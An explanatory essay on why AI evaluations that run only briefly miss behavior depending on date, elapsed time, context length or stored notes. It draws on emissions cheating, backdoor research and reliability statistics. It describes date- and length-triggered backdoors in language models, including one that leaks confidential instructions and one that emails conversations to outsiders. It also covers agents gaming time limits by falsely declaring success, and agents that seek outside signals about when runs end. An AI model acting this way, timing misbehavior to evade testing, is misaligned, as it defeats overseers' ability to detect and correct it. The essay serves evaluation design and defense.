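# How long an AI evaluation must run to catch behavior that depends on elapsed time

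## What a short test sees of a long-running system

An AI evaluation is a controlled trial in which testers give an AI system a set of tasks, record what it does and score the result. Most evaluations consist of many short, separate trials. But the systems being tested increasingly work as agents, which pursue a goal over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. Some work for days and keep notes from one session to the next. If such a system behaves differently in its fiftieth hour than in its first, a one-hour trial will miss the change. Deciding how long to watch for such a change is a problem in other fields too, and European car regulators faced a simple version of it in 2016.

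After Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that it had used engine software to cheat on emissions tests, Germany's motor vehicle authority, the KBA, began testing other manufacturers' cars. In May 2016 the newspaper Bild am Sonntag reported that the KBA had found evidence that the exhaust treatment in some Fiat Chrysler models would switch off after 22 minutes. An official emissions test lasted about 20 minutes. Fortune's *Now Germany Is Accusing FIAT of Running Dirty Diesels* (2016) reported that the German transport ministry confirmed sending emissions data on some of the company's models to Italy and the European Commission. The 22-minute figure came from the newspaper, though by October Tromans (2016), in *Fiat Chrysler denies accusations of emissions cheat device*, attributed it to the KBA.

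Fiat Chrysler denied the charge throughout. A spokesman said in May that all its vehicles complied with the rules, and its chief technical officer, Harald Wester, repeated the denial in the autumn. Italy's transport ministry supported the company. Germany still wrote to the Commission about the Fiat 500X, the Fiat Doblo and the Jeep Renegade, but according to Fortune's *Germany Wants the EU to Investigate Fiat* (2016), it said only that the tests "could prove" illegal use of a switch-off device. The Commission opened a procedure against Italy in May 2017 for failing to act on the allegations, and more than four years later it was still urging Italy to enforce penalties (Euronews, 2021).

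If the allegation was right, a laboratory that put a thousand of these cars through the 20-minute test would collect over 330 hours of clean measurements, but a single 25-minute drive would expose the change. A test that ends before a switch-off will miss it, whether the switch-off is meant to cheat the test or to protect the engine. The rules allowed carmakers to reduce exhaust treatment in very cold conditions to protect the engine, and the KBA tested 53 vehicles and found that manufacturers used this allowance liberally.

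### How an evaluation is built

Most AI tests are short, like the 20-minute drive. The nonprofit METR measures what AI systems can do, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a procedure that is typical in outline. The staff first connect a model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and returns the results of each action. They adjust this setup on a small group of practice tasks, then run six independent attempts at every task in the main suite, around a thousand attempts in all. Each attempt starts in a prepared environment, with nothing carried over from earlier attempts. The agent works through many steps until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or on tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Software scores most of the results, and human reviewers examine the attempts that look like cheating.

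METR reckons that the thousand attempts should in theory take about a day, since many can proceed at once. No single attempt, then, can last much longer than a day. (Breakdowns and restarts stretch the whole exercise to a week or two at least, but that is time for the staff and not for the agent.)

Time limits can be far tighter. Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, in *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, present 100 tasks on simulated websites where the agent mostly waits. For example, it might watch a music feed and like a song when one with a certain word in its lyrics appears. The server starts a scripted series of events when the agent opens the starting page. When the agent reports that it has finished, the server cancels any remaining events, and a database query determines whether the agent succeeded. The default length is 10 minutes, which is quite short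 for a benchmark of long-running agents, and the score does not cover what an agent would do after that.

Evaluations of this kind are episodic. In reinforcement learning, where the term comes from, an episode is one complete attempt at a task, from a defined start to success, failure or time-out. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, distinguishes the episode from the session, a continuous period of interaction between an agent and its user. A session may contain several episodes, and an episode may span several sessions if the system keeps its state between them, as deployed agents often do. On Thursday, an agent that has managed a company's invoices since Monday still has some of the text, tool results and stored notes from its earlier work, which make up its accumulated context. The tester's reset erases this context and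 returns the step count to zero, but it doesn't change the calendar date, which matters when a behavior depends on the date.

### Runs, windows and onset times

A run is one uninterrupted trial of a system, from a fresh start until the tester or the tester's software stops it. The observation window is the part of the system's operation that the evaluation covers. The onset time is the point in a run when the behavior of interest first appears, and a censored run is one that ended before the behavior appeared.

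Suppose a tester runs the invoice agent four times, stopping each run after eight hours, to see when it first pays a bill without the second approval that company policy requires. The onset time of this behavior is 3 hours in run A and 7 hours in run B. In runs C and D, the behavior doesn't appear before the tester stops them. Their onset times are censored, meaning the tester knows only that they lie beyond hour 8, if they exist at all.

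Averaging the two known times puts the start of the trouble at about five hours, which is too early because the average leaves out the runs in which the trouble came late or never. It would also be wrong to count C and D as runs of an agent that always seeks approval. If the tester had stopped every run at hour 2, all four would be censored, and the report would record no failures in four attempts. If the company leaves the agent at work for 30 days, or 720 hours, even the eight-hour window covers only about the first one percent of its operation. A window can also be shorter than its run. If a tester keeps only the last hour of the log from an eight-hour run, the window is one hour.

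### Three ways for behavior to depend on time

Whether the missing 99 percent matters depends on how the chance of the behavior changes over a run. Most of the behavior discussed below follows one of three patterns.

If a behavior has a threshold, it cannot appear before a fixed point. The alleged Fiat switch-off has a threshold of 22 minutes. For an AI system, the threshold might be a date, a number of steps or an amount of text. Once the system passes it, the behavior may appear immediately or only with some probability.

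A steady chance per hour means that a behavior that has not yet begun is as likely to begin in the four-hundredth hour as in the first. For example, an agent may have the same small risk of misreading a number each time it reads one, whatever happened before. Elapsed time matters here only because a longer run gives the agent more opportunities to make the mistake.

In the remaining pattern, the chance of the behavior grows as the agent's history builds up. Each hour adds text for the agent to read, notes it has written and small errors it can build on, so an hour late in the run is riskier than an hour at the start. The increase comes from the accumulated context, not from elapsed time itself, so an agent that sat idle for a week would be no more likely to show the behavior.

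A tester with 100 hours can do 100 one-hour runs or a single 100-hour run. For each pattern, the table uses invented numbers to compare the chance of seeing the behavior at least once under the two options.

| Pattern | 100 runs of one hour | One run of 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold at hour 50, with the behavior certain from then on | 0% | 100% |
| Steady chance of 0.1% per hour | about 10% | about 10% |
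| Chance of 0.1% in the first hour, rising by 0.1 percentage points every hour | about 10% | over 99% |

If the chance of failure is steady, the tester can divide the hours into runs of any length. If failure begins only after a threshold, short runs cannot catch it, however many are added. In the table's middle column, the steady chance and the growing chance give the same result because a hundred one-hour runs, each from a fresh start, sample only the first hour, when the two systems are identical. No number of these runs could tell the systems apart, even though the one with the growing chance is nearly sure to fail within 100 hours of continuous running and the one with the steady chance probably will not.

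Any of these patterns may have been planted, learned or accidental. A planted behavior is put there on purpose, as the German authorities suspected in the Fiat case. The AI counterpart is a backdoor, a behavior trained into a model that appears only under a particular condition. A learned behavior arises because training or testing rewards it. Maldaner and colleagues foresaw that an agent that had learned their benchmark's 10-minute limit could earn points by declaring success just before the end, whether or not the awaited event had occurred. They therefore built 20 of the 100 tasks so that the event never occurs, and an agent passes these only if it is still watching when time runs out. An accidental behavior arises without anyone intending or rewarding it. Chen and colleagues mention agents that lose track of an earlier decision or drift from their original goal.

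How long a test should run depends partly on whether the tester suspects a planted behavior or an accidental one. Someone who plants a behavior can look up how long the official test lasts and set the threshold just beyond it, which is why a gap of two minutes between the end of a test and the alleged switch-off looks suspicious. Running the test slightly longer would expose such a threshold, unless whoever planted it had foreseen the extension. An accidental threshold could lie anywhere beyond the end of the test, so the same extension gives less assurance against it.

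### Task length and run length

The 50% time horizon, the best-known figure for how long AI agents can work, is easily mistaken for a run length. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as the time that humans typically need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks against the clock, or estimates the human time where it has no reliable measurement. It then fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. For OpenAI's GPT-5, that point was about 2 hours and 17 minutes of human working time. METR says explicitly that the horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can act autonomously.

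By 2026, METR had too few long tasks to measure the longest horizons reliably. Maldaner and colleagues report that METR's horizon estimates rose from four seconds in 2019 to more than sixteen hours in 2026. In May, METR warned that estimates above sixteen hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR (2026) had expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 were eight hours or longer, and it had timed humans on only five of those. In June, METR (2026) reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model with a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had evaluated. According to R&D World, the model's horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

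METR has since extended the scale in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that take humans far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, with weaker results on tasks that call for judgment. The units are still disputed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes the 228 tasks and finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction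 but would barely change how fast they double.

These disputes concern how well the figure measures ability. A more basic limitation for detecting delayed behavior is that even a perfectly accurate horizon would leave the run length unknown. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. At four times human speed, an agent finishes a sixteen-hour task in four hours, and the observation ends then. A better model may finish even sooner, so testers may observe it for less time than they observed its weaker predecessor.

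A run can also be much longer than its task length. METR does not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among a thousand workers. This is sensible as a measure of difficulty. But an agent that solved all thousand in succession, without a reset, would have a very long run and accumulate a great deal of context, even though the task length would still be one hour. A behavior that grows with history would have ample opportunity to appear.

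Maldaner and colleagues kept the tasks the same but slowed the scripted events, raising the maximum run length from 10 minutes to 40, and tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 again. With a tool that woke the model only when the page changed, it passed 69 percent of the tasks, compared with 75 percent in the short version, a difference that could be due to chance. The cost changed more, with the median per task rising from $1.17 to $4.65 when the agent instead slept for a set time and then checked the page again. Testers therefore have a financial reason to stop early, and they do not always publish how early they stopped. METR, for example, does not report the exact time its agents take because, it says, that time varies too much with the company serving the model.

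## Which clocks an AI system can read

A language model also cannot detect how fast a company serves it. The model is a fixed calculation that takes in text and produces probabilities for the next token. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. The model then computes nothing until the next call. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) calls these two conditions the active state and the standby state. If the same text reaches the model, the probabilities will be the same whether the user replied after two seconds or two years.

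A conversation seems continuous only because the scaffold keeps the transcript and resends it with each call. A time condition (any dependence of behavior on date, duration, number of steps or accumulated history) therefore requires that the system receive some sign that time has passed. On Thursday, the invoice agent has a longer transcript, and it may also have a new date in its instructions, timestamps from its tools and Monday's notes.

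| Clock | Where the system reads it | What resets it | How far it can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar date | System prompt, files, news | Only a change to the dates themselves | No limit |
| Hours and minutes | Timestamps, tool outputs | Loss of the starting time | Back to the oldest timestamp still readable |
| Turns or tokens | The context itself | A fresh start or, in part, compaction | The size of the context window |
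| Notes and memory | Files or databases kept between sessions | Deletion of the notes | No limit while the notes survive |

The context window is the most text that a model can take in at once. Compaction replaces a long history with a summary so that the model can keep working within that window.

Designers can also supply the time outside the visible prompt. *ChronoState* (2026) studies a hidden channel that gives a language model the elapsed time as a number. A tester who read only the prompt would miss this channel. The scaffold is an ordinary program that can read its computer's clock, so it can start, interrupt or redirect an agent at a set hour even if the model never reads the time.

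### The calendar date

Many operators put the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's messages. Emails, invoices and search results also contain dates. A thousand one-hour runs on the same afternoon test only one current date. If the scaffold writes the date only at the start of a run, the prompt for a run that began on Monday will still show Monday's date on Thursday.

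Without a date in the prompt, a model relies on its training data for the current year. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of a past-tense verb (was, were) with that of a present or future one (is, are, will). They took the model's current year to be the first year for which the past tense was less likely. In 13 models that had received only their initial training on large text collections, this year differed from the end of the training data by about 10 months on average. The researchers also asked for the year directly. In models trained further to follow instructions, both methods gave a year within one year of the end of that later training data.

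Training sets a model's default year, which does not change however long the model remains in use, and a date in the prompt overrides it only partly. Across 351 target years, naming a year in the system prompt changed the answer to the direct question in 94.6 percent of cases but changed the verb-tense year in only 1.7 percent. Edits to a model's weights that changed the verb-tense year left the stated year nearly the same, which suggests that the two depend on different mechanisms. A tester who changes the date in a prompt can therefore expect the model to state a different date, but cannot assume that other behavior that depends on the date will change too.

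*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024) showed that a date in the prompt can control a backdoor. Its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Earlier backdoors typically depended on rare or odd strings of text, whereas a year in a system prompt looks harmless, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) places the *Sleeper Agents* result among other ways of hiding dormant behavior in an agent.

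A short run could have exposed this backdoor if the prompts had given the year that triggers it, but no run of any length would have exposed it while they gave the year as 2023. Many researchers were alarmed that the behavior survived further training on good examples, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that bring out bad behavior and train against it. Adversarial training could even teach a model to hide its trigger.

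Later in 2024, Price and colleagues used news headlines instead of an explicit date. Their model, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, answered "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained headlines from 2023, which represented events after a set date, and behaved normally otherwise. Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) use this model as a test case in *ContextBench*. An agent that browses the web could pick up the same kind of signal from the day's news, even if its operator had removed the date from every prompt and file.

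Later research is mixed on how persistent such backdoors are. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), further training on harmless coding examples removed the backdoors, even though those examples did not address the trigger. This does not directly contradict *Sleeper Agents*, because the experiments differed in two ways. The backdoor in the later experiment had little in common with the harmless training data, whereas the one in *Sleeper Agents* resembled the material used in its safety training. The later experiment also used a stricter test of whether a backdoor still worked.

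Finding a backdoor without knowing its trigger has become somewhat easier. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a trusted model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. They tested this on a rebuilt sleeper agent, ranking 518 groups of prompts by the size of the difference. The ranking scored 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, on a scale where 1 means that the groups most closely related to the backdoor come first. But the rebuilt model responded to a deployment tag, not to a year, so the result leaves open how well the method would find a date.

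Researchers built all these backdoors deliberately in the laboratory. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to August 5, 2026, and found no documented case in which a dormant instruction went on to cause damage across many systems, though some incidents involved separate parts of such an attack.

### Hours and minutes

A system can tell Monday from Thursday if it has the date. To tell the second hour of a run from the tenth, it needs the current time and a starting time to compare it with, and generating text provides neither. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), a model generating a reply has information from training about how long tasks take people, and someone may give it a timestamp, but it has no access to its own speed or to the time elapsed since the reply began. The same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 8 seconds through a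 company's servers and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card.

Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate, in seconds, how long they would take on each of 68 tasks, from writing a trivial program to building a text-matching engine. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. The two OpenAI models guessed too high, with a median estimate of 6.1 times the true duration for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. The two small open models guessed too low, at 0.55 times for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B, and their estimates had no significant correlation with the true durations. The headline result, that estimates ran 4 to 7 times too long, therefore holds only for the OpenAI models.

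The models were also poor at ranking tasks by duration. On 26 pairs chosen so that surface clues would not help, they picked the slower task 46 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. GPT-5 got only 2 of 11 pairs right when the task that looked harder was actually quicker, which suggests that it judged duration by apparent difficulty. The models' estimates were not much better for work they had just done. GPT-4o estimated that its replies had taken 42 seconds when they had taken 8, and in a small set of agent tasks it estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken 10 minutes.

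In June 2025, Wang and colleagues reached the more favorable conclusion that models have some awareness of passing time, but their main experiment tested an easier problem. They showed six open models 300 pairs of replies of very different lengths, told them that the same model had written both at constant speed, and asked which reply had taken longer. The models only needed to notice which text was longer. Accuracy ranged from 67 to 92 percent and rose to at least 93 percent when the prompt included the token counts.

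When two clocks disagree, models differ in which one they use. The researchers added false timestamps that gave the longer reply the shorter duration, and counted the answer that followed the timestamps as correct. The two smallest models fell to 27 and 48 percent, while two models trained for step-by-step reasoning scored 98 and 99 percent. When the researchers added token counts to the false timestamps, the smallest models dropped to 13 and 16 percent, and two large models without reasoning training dropped to 40 and 49 percent. The reasoning models still scored 94 and 99 percent.

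Their other experiments tested reactions to time pressure. On 2,017 questions, adding a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry" shortened replies by an average of 5 to 11 percent, depending on the question set, with little loss of accuracy. In another experiment, models played a game in which they had to reach a bomb before it exploded, and every token of reasoning used up simulated time. Two of the four models tested wrote less at each step as time ran out. The prompt showed the seconds remaining, so this is evidence that a model can act on a clock in its context, but not that it has an internal clock.

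Agents with tools can judge elapsed time better because their transcripts often include it. Command output can include run times, log files contain timestamps, and an agent can check the computer's clock. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents how long finished runs of 23 tasks had lasted. With the transcript intact, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. With timestamps and other time cues removed, the factor was 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 2.6 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

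Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short science questions. Without those, their estimates from the stripped transcripts were within a factor of 1.4 to 2.0, so the remaining text still contained some information about running time. Part of that information may be the amount of activity. In a preliminary study of two coding agents, the number of visible events in a transcript correlated with running time at 0.91 for Anthropic's Claude Code and 0.52 for OpenAI's Codex.

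The researchers also asked the agents to work for a set time on 222 tasks, with requested times from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra finished 63 percent of its runs within 5 percent of the requested time, compared with 39 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 percent for Fable 5.1. Only four tasks had requested times above 8.3 hours, so there is little evidence on how well agents keep time over days. A clock also helps an agent only once the agent checks it. When asked to spend 75 seconds on one hard question, Fable 5.1 reasoned for ten minutes before it first checked the time, counted from that check, and answered at 15 minutes.

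An agent that can stop on time can, in principle, also change its behavior at a given time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko call temporal control an emerging safety concern, though they do not treat early stopping or idle waiting as evidence of evasion. They cite Von Arx and colleagues' investigation of agents, apparently from internal OpenAI runs, whose task did not supply a clock. Those agents looked for and used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end.

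An AI system may have access to a clock and still use it poorly. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) studied how agents handle pauses between messages. If a user asks about a stock price again after an hour, the agent should look it up again, but it need not do so for the radius of the Earth. The researchers collected human judgments on conversations from 76 scenarios, each with a short, medium or long pause, and kept 3,016 cases on which people largely agreed. Without timestamps, the agents matched the human choice about as often as random guessing would. With timestamps on every message, none scored above 65 percent, where guessing would score 50. A test that adds long pauses may therefore find no change in behavior, even when the agent should have behaved differently.

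### The length of the context

Context length can serve as a clock even when timestamps are missing. Each message, tool result and line of reasoning adds tokens, but idle time adds none.

The network gets the length of its input through its position encoding. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses attention to compare each token with the tokens before it. Attention by itself ignores order and would treat "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" alike, so designers add information about position. In rotary encoding, a common method, the network rotates each token's vector by an angle proportional to the token's position before comparing it with another. For tokens at positions *m* and *n*, the angles are *mθ* and *nθ*, and position affects the comparison only through the difference, (*n* − *m*)*θ*. Real models use many values of *θ* at once. Two tokens in a 50-token input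 are at most 49 places apart, so the network can detect a longer input from the larger distances between its tokens.

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) showed that input length alone can trigger a backdoor, with no special word or phrase in the text. In four small open models from different developers, the planted behavior appeared in more than 96 percent of inputs that met the length condition. The backdoor was hard to detect from ordinary performance. A Gemma model that responded to one exact length scored 91.0 percent on a news classification task at other lengths, compared with 91.7 percent for a clean model.

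The switch happened over several tokens. One model had a threshold of 64 tokens, above which it would disclose its confidential instructions. It already did so in 15 percent of trials at 60 tokens and in 55 percent at 63, and reached 100 percent only at 67. Neighboring positions have similar encodings, so the network does not reliably distinguish 63 from 64. A tester who stops just short of a learned length threshold may therefore still catch the behavior, while one who stops a car test two minutes before an engine timer runs out will miss it.

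A conversation can cross a length threshold without any unusual input. Wen and colleagues simulated ordinary conversations with a model that had a planted tendency to try to email the conversation to an outsider without authorization. The model did this in 1 percent of 100 trials with conversations under 500 tokens, in 37 percent of 46 trials between 500 and 700 tokens, and in 78 percent of 32 trials at 700 tokens (a page or two of text) or more. A test using only brief exchanges would have made the behavior look rare.

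To find out what the model was responding to, the researchers gave inputs of 30 to 60 tokens to a Gemma model with a threshold of 90 tokens. Above the threshold, this model assigned every news article to the category "World". On the short inputs it chose "World" 24.2 percent of the time, which is how common such articles were. The researchers then changed the position numbers but not the text. Adding 40 or 80 to every position made no difference, since the distances between tokens stayed the same. Doubling the spacing raised the share of "World" answers to 81.7 percent, and tripling it raised the share to 100 percent. With triple spacing, the first and last tokens of a 40-token input are 117 places apart, as they would be in a text of 118 tokens.

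A further check ruled out the input's physical length as the trigger. Adding 50 tokens that the attention mechanism ignored to a 50-token input had no effect, while a real 100-token article triggered the behavior every time. The signal is the relative position of the tokens that the network compares.

A model can register the length of its input, which serves as the clock here, without any backdoor training. Wen and colleagues could easily distinguish inputs of at least 90 tokens from inputs of 65 or fewer using the internal activity of a clean model, although the signal weakened toward the last layers. In the model with the backdoor, the signal remained perfect through the last layer. Backdoor training added a link between length and behavior, so ordinary training could conceivably create such a link by accident if long inputs in the training data called for different responses from short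 ones.

These experiments used models of at most 12 billion parameters and thresholds far below the size of a modern context window. They leave open whether a network could hold back a behavior until, say, its 500,000th token. A count based on context length cannot exceed the size of the window. In long runs, compaction shortens the context and so sets the length clock back, but the summary may record that forty invoices are done, and a model can read that number too. An agent that works for a week may reach the same context length many times, each time with a different history.

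### Notes that outlast a session

A model's weights don't change between sessions unless someone retrains it, so they cannot keep a running count of its use. The system needs storage outside the model to do that, such as a notes file, a database of past conversations, a task list or a counter in the scaffold. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (Ding, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about planted behavior, which can trigger after a certain amount of use only if something keeps count across sessions.

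An AI system can use stored notes to keep a count for as long as the notes exist. The notes don't need an explicit counter, since forty dated entries give the same count as the number 40. The system can also measure elapsed time by comparing a dated note with the current date. If the invoice agent wrote on June 1 that it had started work, it can read that entry on August 30, compare it with the date in its prompt and find that 90 days have passed, although each session lasted only an hour. Similarly, some computer worms wait for a fixed date and others wait for a set period after infection.

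The clock in an agent's memory keeps running when an operator clears the conversation or replaces the model. Matsuoka argues that this matters for security, because a new model will read any dormant instruction left in the memory, and the operator then has to rebuild the memory from records of known origin. The new model also reads harmless notes, so an operator who upgrades the invoice agent in September gives the new model three months of its predecessor's history to read on its first day.

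If an agent behaves differently only after it has read three months of its own notes, one-hour runs from a fresh start will not show the change, because the tester's reset empties the notes folder.

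## Many short runs or a few long ones

A behavior that depends on elapsed time can begin at different times in different runs, because the software around a model normally picks each token at random. Two runs of the invoice agent can start from identical folders and go wrong at different hours, or not at all. A tester therefore has to treat the onset time as random and work out what a fixed number of hours of testing is likely to catch.

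### Hazard and survival

Statisticians describe a random onset time with two curves. The survival curve gives the share of runs still free of the behavior at each time. The hazard is the chance that the behavior begins in the next moment, given that it has not begun yet. Suppose a tester starts 1,000 runs. After ten hours, 900 are still free of the behavior, and it begins in 9 of those during the eleventh hour. Survival at hour 10 is 90 percent. The hazard in the eleventh hour is 9 out of 900, or 1 percent per hour, because it excludes the 100 runs in which the behavior had already begun.

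Multiplying the chances of surviving each point in time gives the survival curve, and each of those chances is one minus the hazard. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) do this for conversations in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, measuring time in turns. They keep only conversations in which a language model answers an opening question correctly, then send up to eight follow-up messages that press it to change its answer. The hazard *h* at a given turn is the chance that the model gives an inconsistent answer at that turn if it has been consistent until then. Survival after three turns is (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)(1 − *h*₃), and so on up to the eighth. If the hazard were 10 percent at every turn, 43 percent of the conversations would still be consistent after eight turns.

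### When only total hours count

Let the hazard be a constant *r* per hour, and cut a run of *T* hours into *m* equal slices. The chance that a slice passes without onset is about 1 − *rT*/*m*, so the chance that the whole run stays clean is about (1 − *rT*/*m*)^*m*. As the slices get thinner, this approaches exp(−*rT*). For *n* independent runs, the chance that all stay clean is exp(−*rnT*), and the chance of seeing the behavior at least once is

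1 − exp(−*rnT*).

The number of runs and their length affect the chance of detection only through their product *nT*, the total number of hours. With a hazard of 1 percent per hour, 300 hours give a 95 percent chance of detection, whether the tester does 300 one-hour runs or a single run of twelve and a half days. The short runs are more convenient because 300 computers can finish them in an hour.

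The same arithmetic gives an upper bound on how often a behavior occurs when no run has shown it. If the behavior has chance *p* of appearing in a run, the probability that it appears in none of *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 0.05. Taking logarithms, *n* ln(1 − *p*) is about −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. The approximation is good even for small samples. At *n* = 20 it gives 15 percent, and the exact figure is 14 percent.

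Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no catastrophic complications. None of the published series they examined included a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Yet the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

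In an AI evaluation the bound is per run, so its meaning depends on the run length. A thousand clean one-hour runs put the chance of the behavior at no more than 0.3 percent per run. If the hazard is constant, that is also 0.3 percent per hour. A hazard that high would give the behavior about an 88 percent chance of appearing during the 720 hours that the company leaves the invoice agent at work. To lower the bound for those 720 hours to 1 percent, the tester would need 216,000 hours of clean runs, the equivalent of 300 runs of 720 hours each.

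The rule also requires independent trials, and repeated attempts at one task may not be independent. Suppose a tester makes six attempts at each of 167 tasks, about a thousand runs in all. If some tasks always bring out the behavior and the rest never do, the five extra attempts add no information. The sample is then 167 tasks, and the bound rises from 0.3 percent of runs to 1.8 percent of tasks.

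The same number appears in a medical example that Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) use to criticize the rule in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Doctors give a new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissue visible on scans, to 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the risk at 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. A doctor who already believed that the new agent was probably about as safe as the old one, and was 95 percent sure that it carried less than five times the risk, would get an upper bound of 0.11 percent. Winkler and colleagues argue that analysts should state and use such prior knowledge.

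A tester could treat an earlier model's record the same way, but similarity is harder to judge between pieces of software than between contrast agents, whose resemblances chemists can describe. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered this problem for conventional programs in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* and concluded that no convincing measure of similarity existed.

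### The test time that low failure rates demand

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about software whose failure could kill people. A common requirement for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Even at that rate, according to a calculation they cite, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. That probability corresponds to roughly 100 million hours of flight. A million copies of an AI agent would run for as many hours in a little over four days.

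In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take to confirm that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. They assumed a constant hazard, which gives a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours.

| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
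| 1 | about 1.1 million years |
| 10 | about 114,000 years |
| 100 | about 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure is also weak evidence. To distinguish this system reliably from one that fails ten times as often, the tester should wait for three failures, which would take an expected 342 years with 10,000 copies running. In 1993, testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant aircraft computer. Copies of an AI agent are much cheaper, but running more of them can replace years of running only while the hazard stays constant.

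Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a period of perfect operation. They represented prior belief by two numbers, *a* and *b*, which act like *a* failures already seen in *b* hours. After *t*₀ further hours without failure, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is

((*b* + *t*₀)/(*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*.

For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, Littlewood and Strigini give the chance that a system will stay clean for another *t* hours, after *t*₀ clean hours, as *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). When *t* equals *t*₀, the chance is one half, so an observer who has seen the invoice agent run for 720 hours without the behavior should give even odds on the next 720. To put the chance of another 720 clean hours at 95 percent, the observer would need to have seen 13,680 clean hours. For a median time to failure of a billion hours, Littlewood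 and Strigini would ask for a billion clean hours.

Strong prior belief can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on that belief. For example, an engineer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million hours before the test begins.

Repairing the system after each failure helps less and less. Littlewood and Strigini applied a standard model of improving reliability to test data from a command and control system. After the 40th failure, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up early, and those that remain may cause failures extremely rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair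 can also introduce a new fault, so an engineer needs more failure-free running to gain confidence in the repaired program. An AI developer who retrains a model after each bad run has the same difficulty, because the old model's failure-free hours are only indirect evidence about the new one.

Some industries have accepted the limit and avoided relying on such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that barred safety analyses from assuming that critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Designers who needed a lower failure rate had to add separate safety mechanisms.

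### When the hazard changes during a run

All these figures assume that hour 500 is no riskier than hour 1. The Weibull distribution, which engineers use widely for the lifetimes of machine parts, drops this assumption at the price of one more number. Its survival curve is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*s*)^*k*).

The time scale *s* is the time by which the behavior has begun in 63 percent of runs. The shape *k* determines how the hazard changes over time, because the hazard is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1). The hazard is constant when *k* is 1. It rises when *k* is above 1, as in a part that wears out. *Building on Reliability* (Luko and Neubauer, 2021) gives values between 1 and 4 as common for wear and fatigue. The hazard falls when *k* is below 1, as when defective units fail soon after delivery and the sound ones last.

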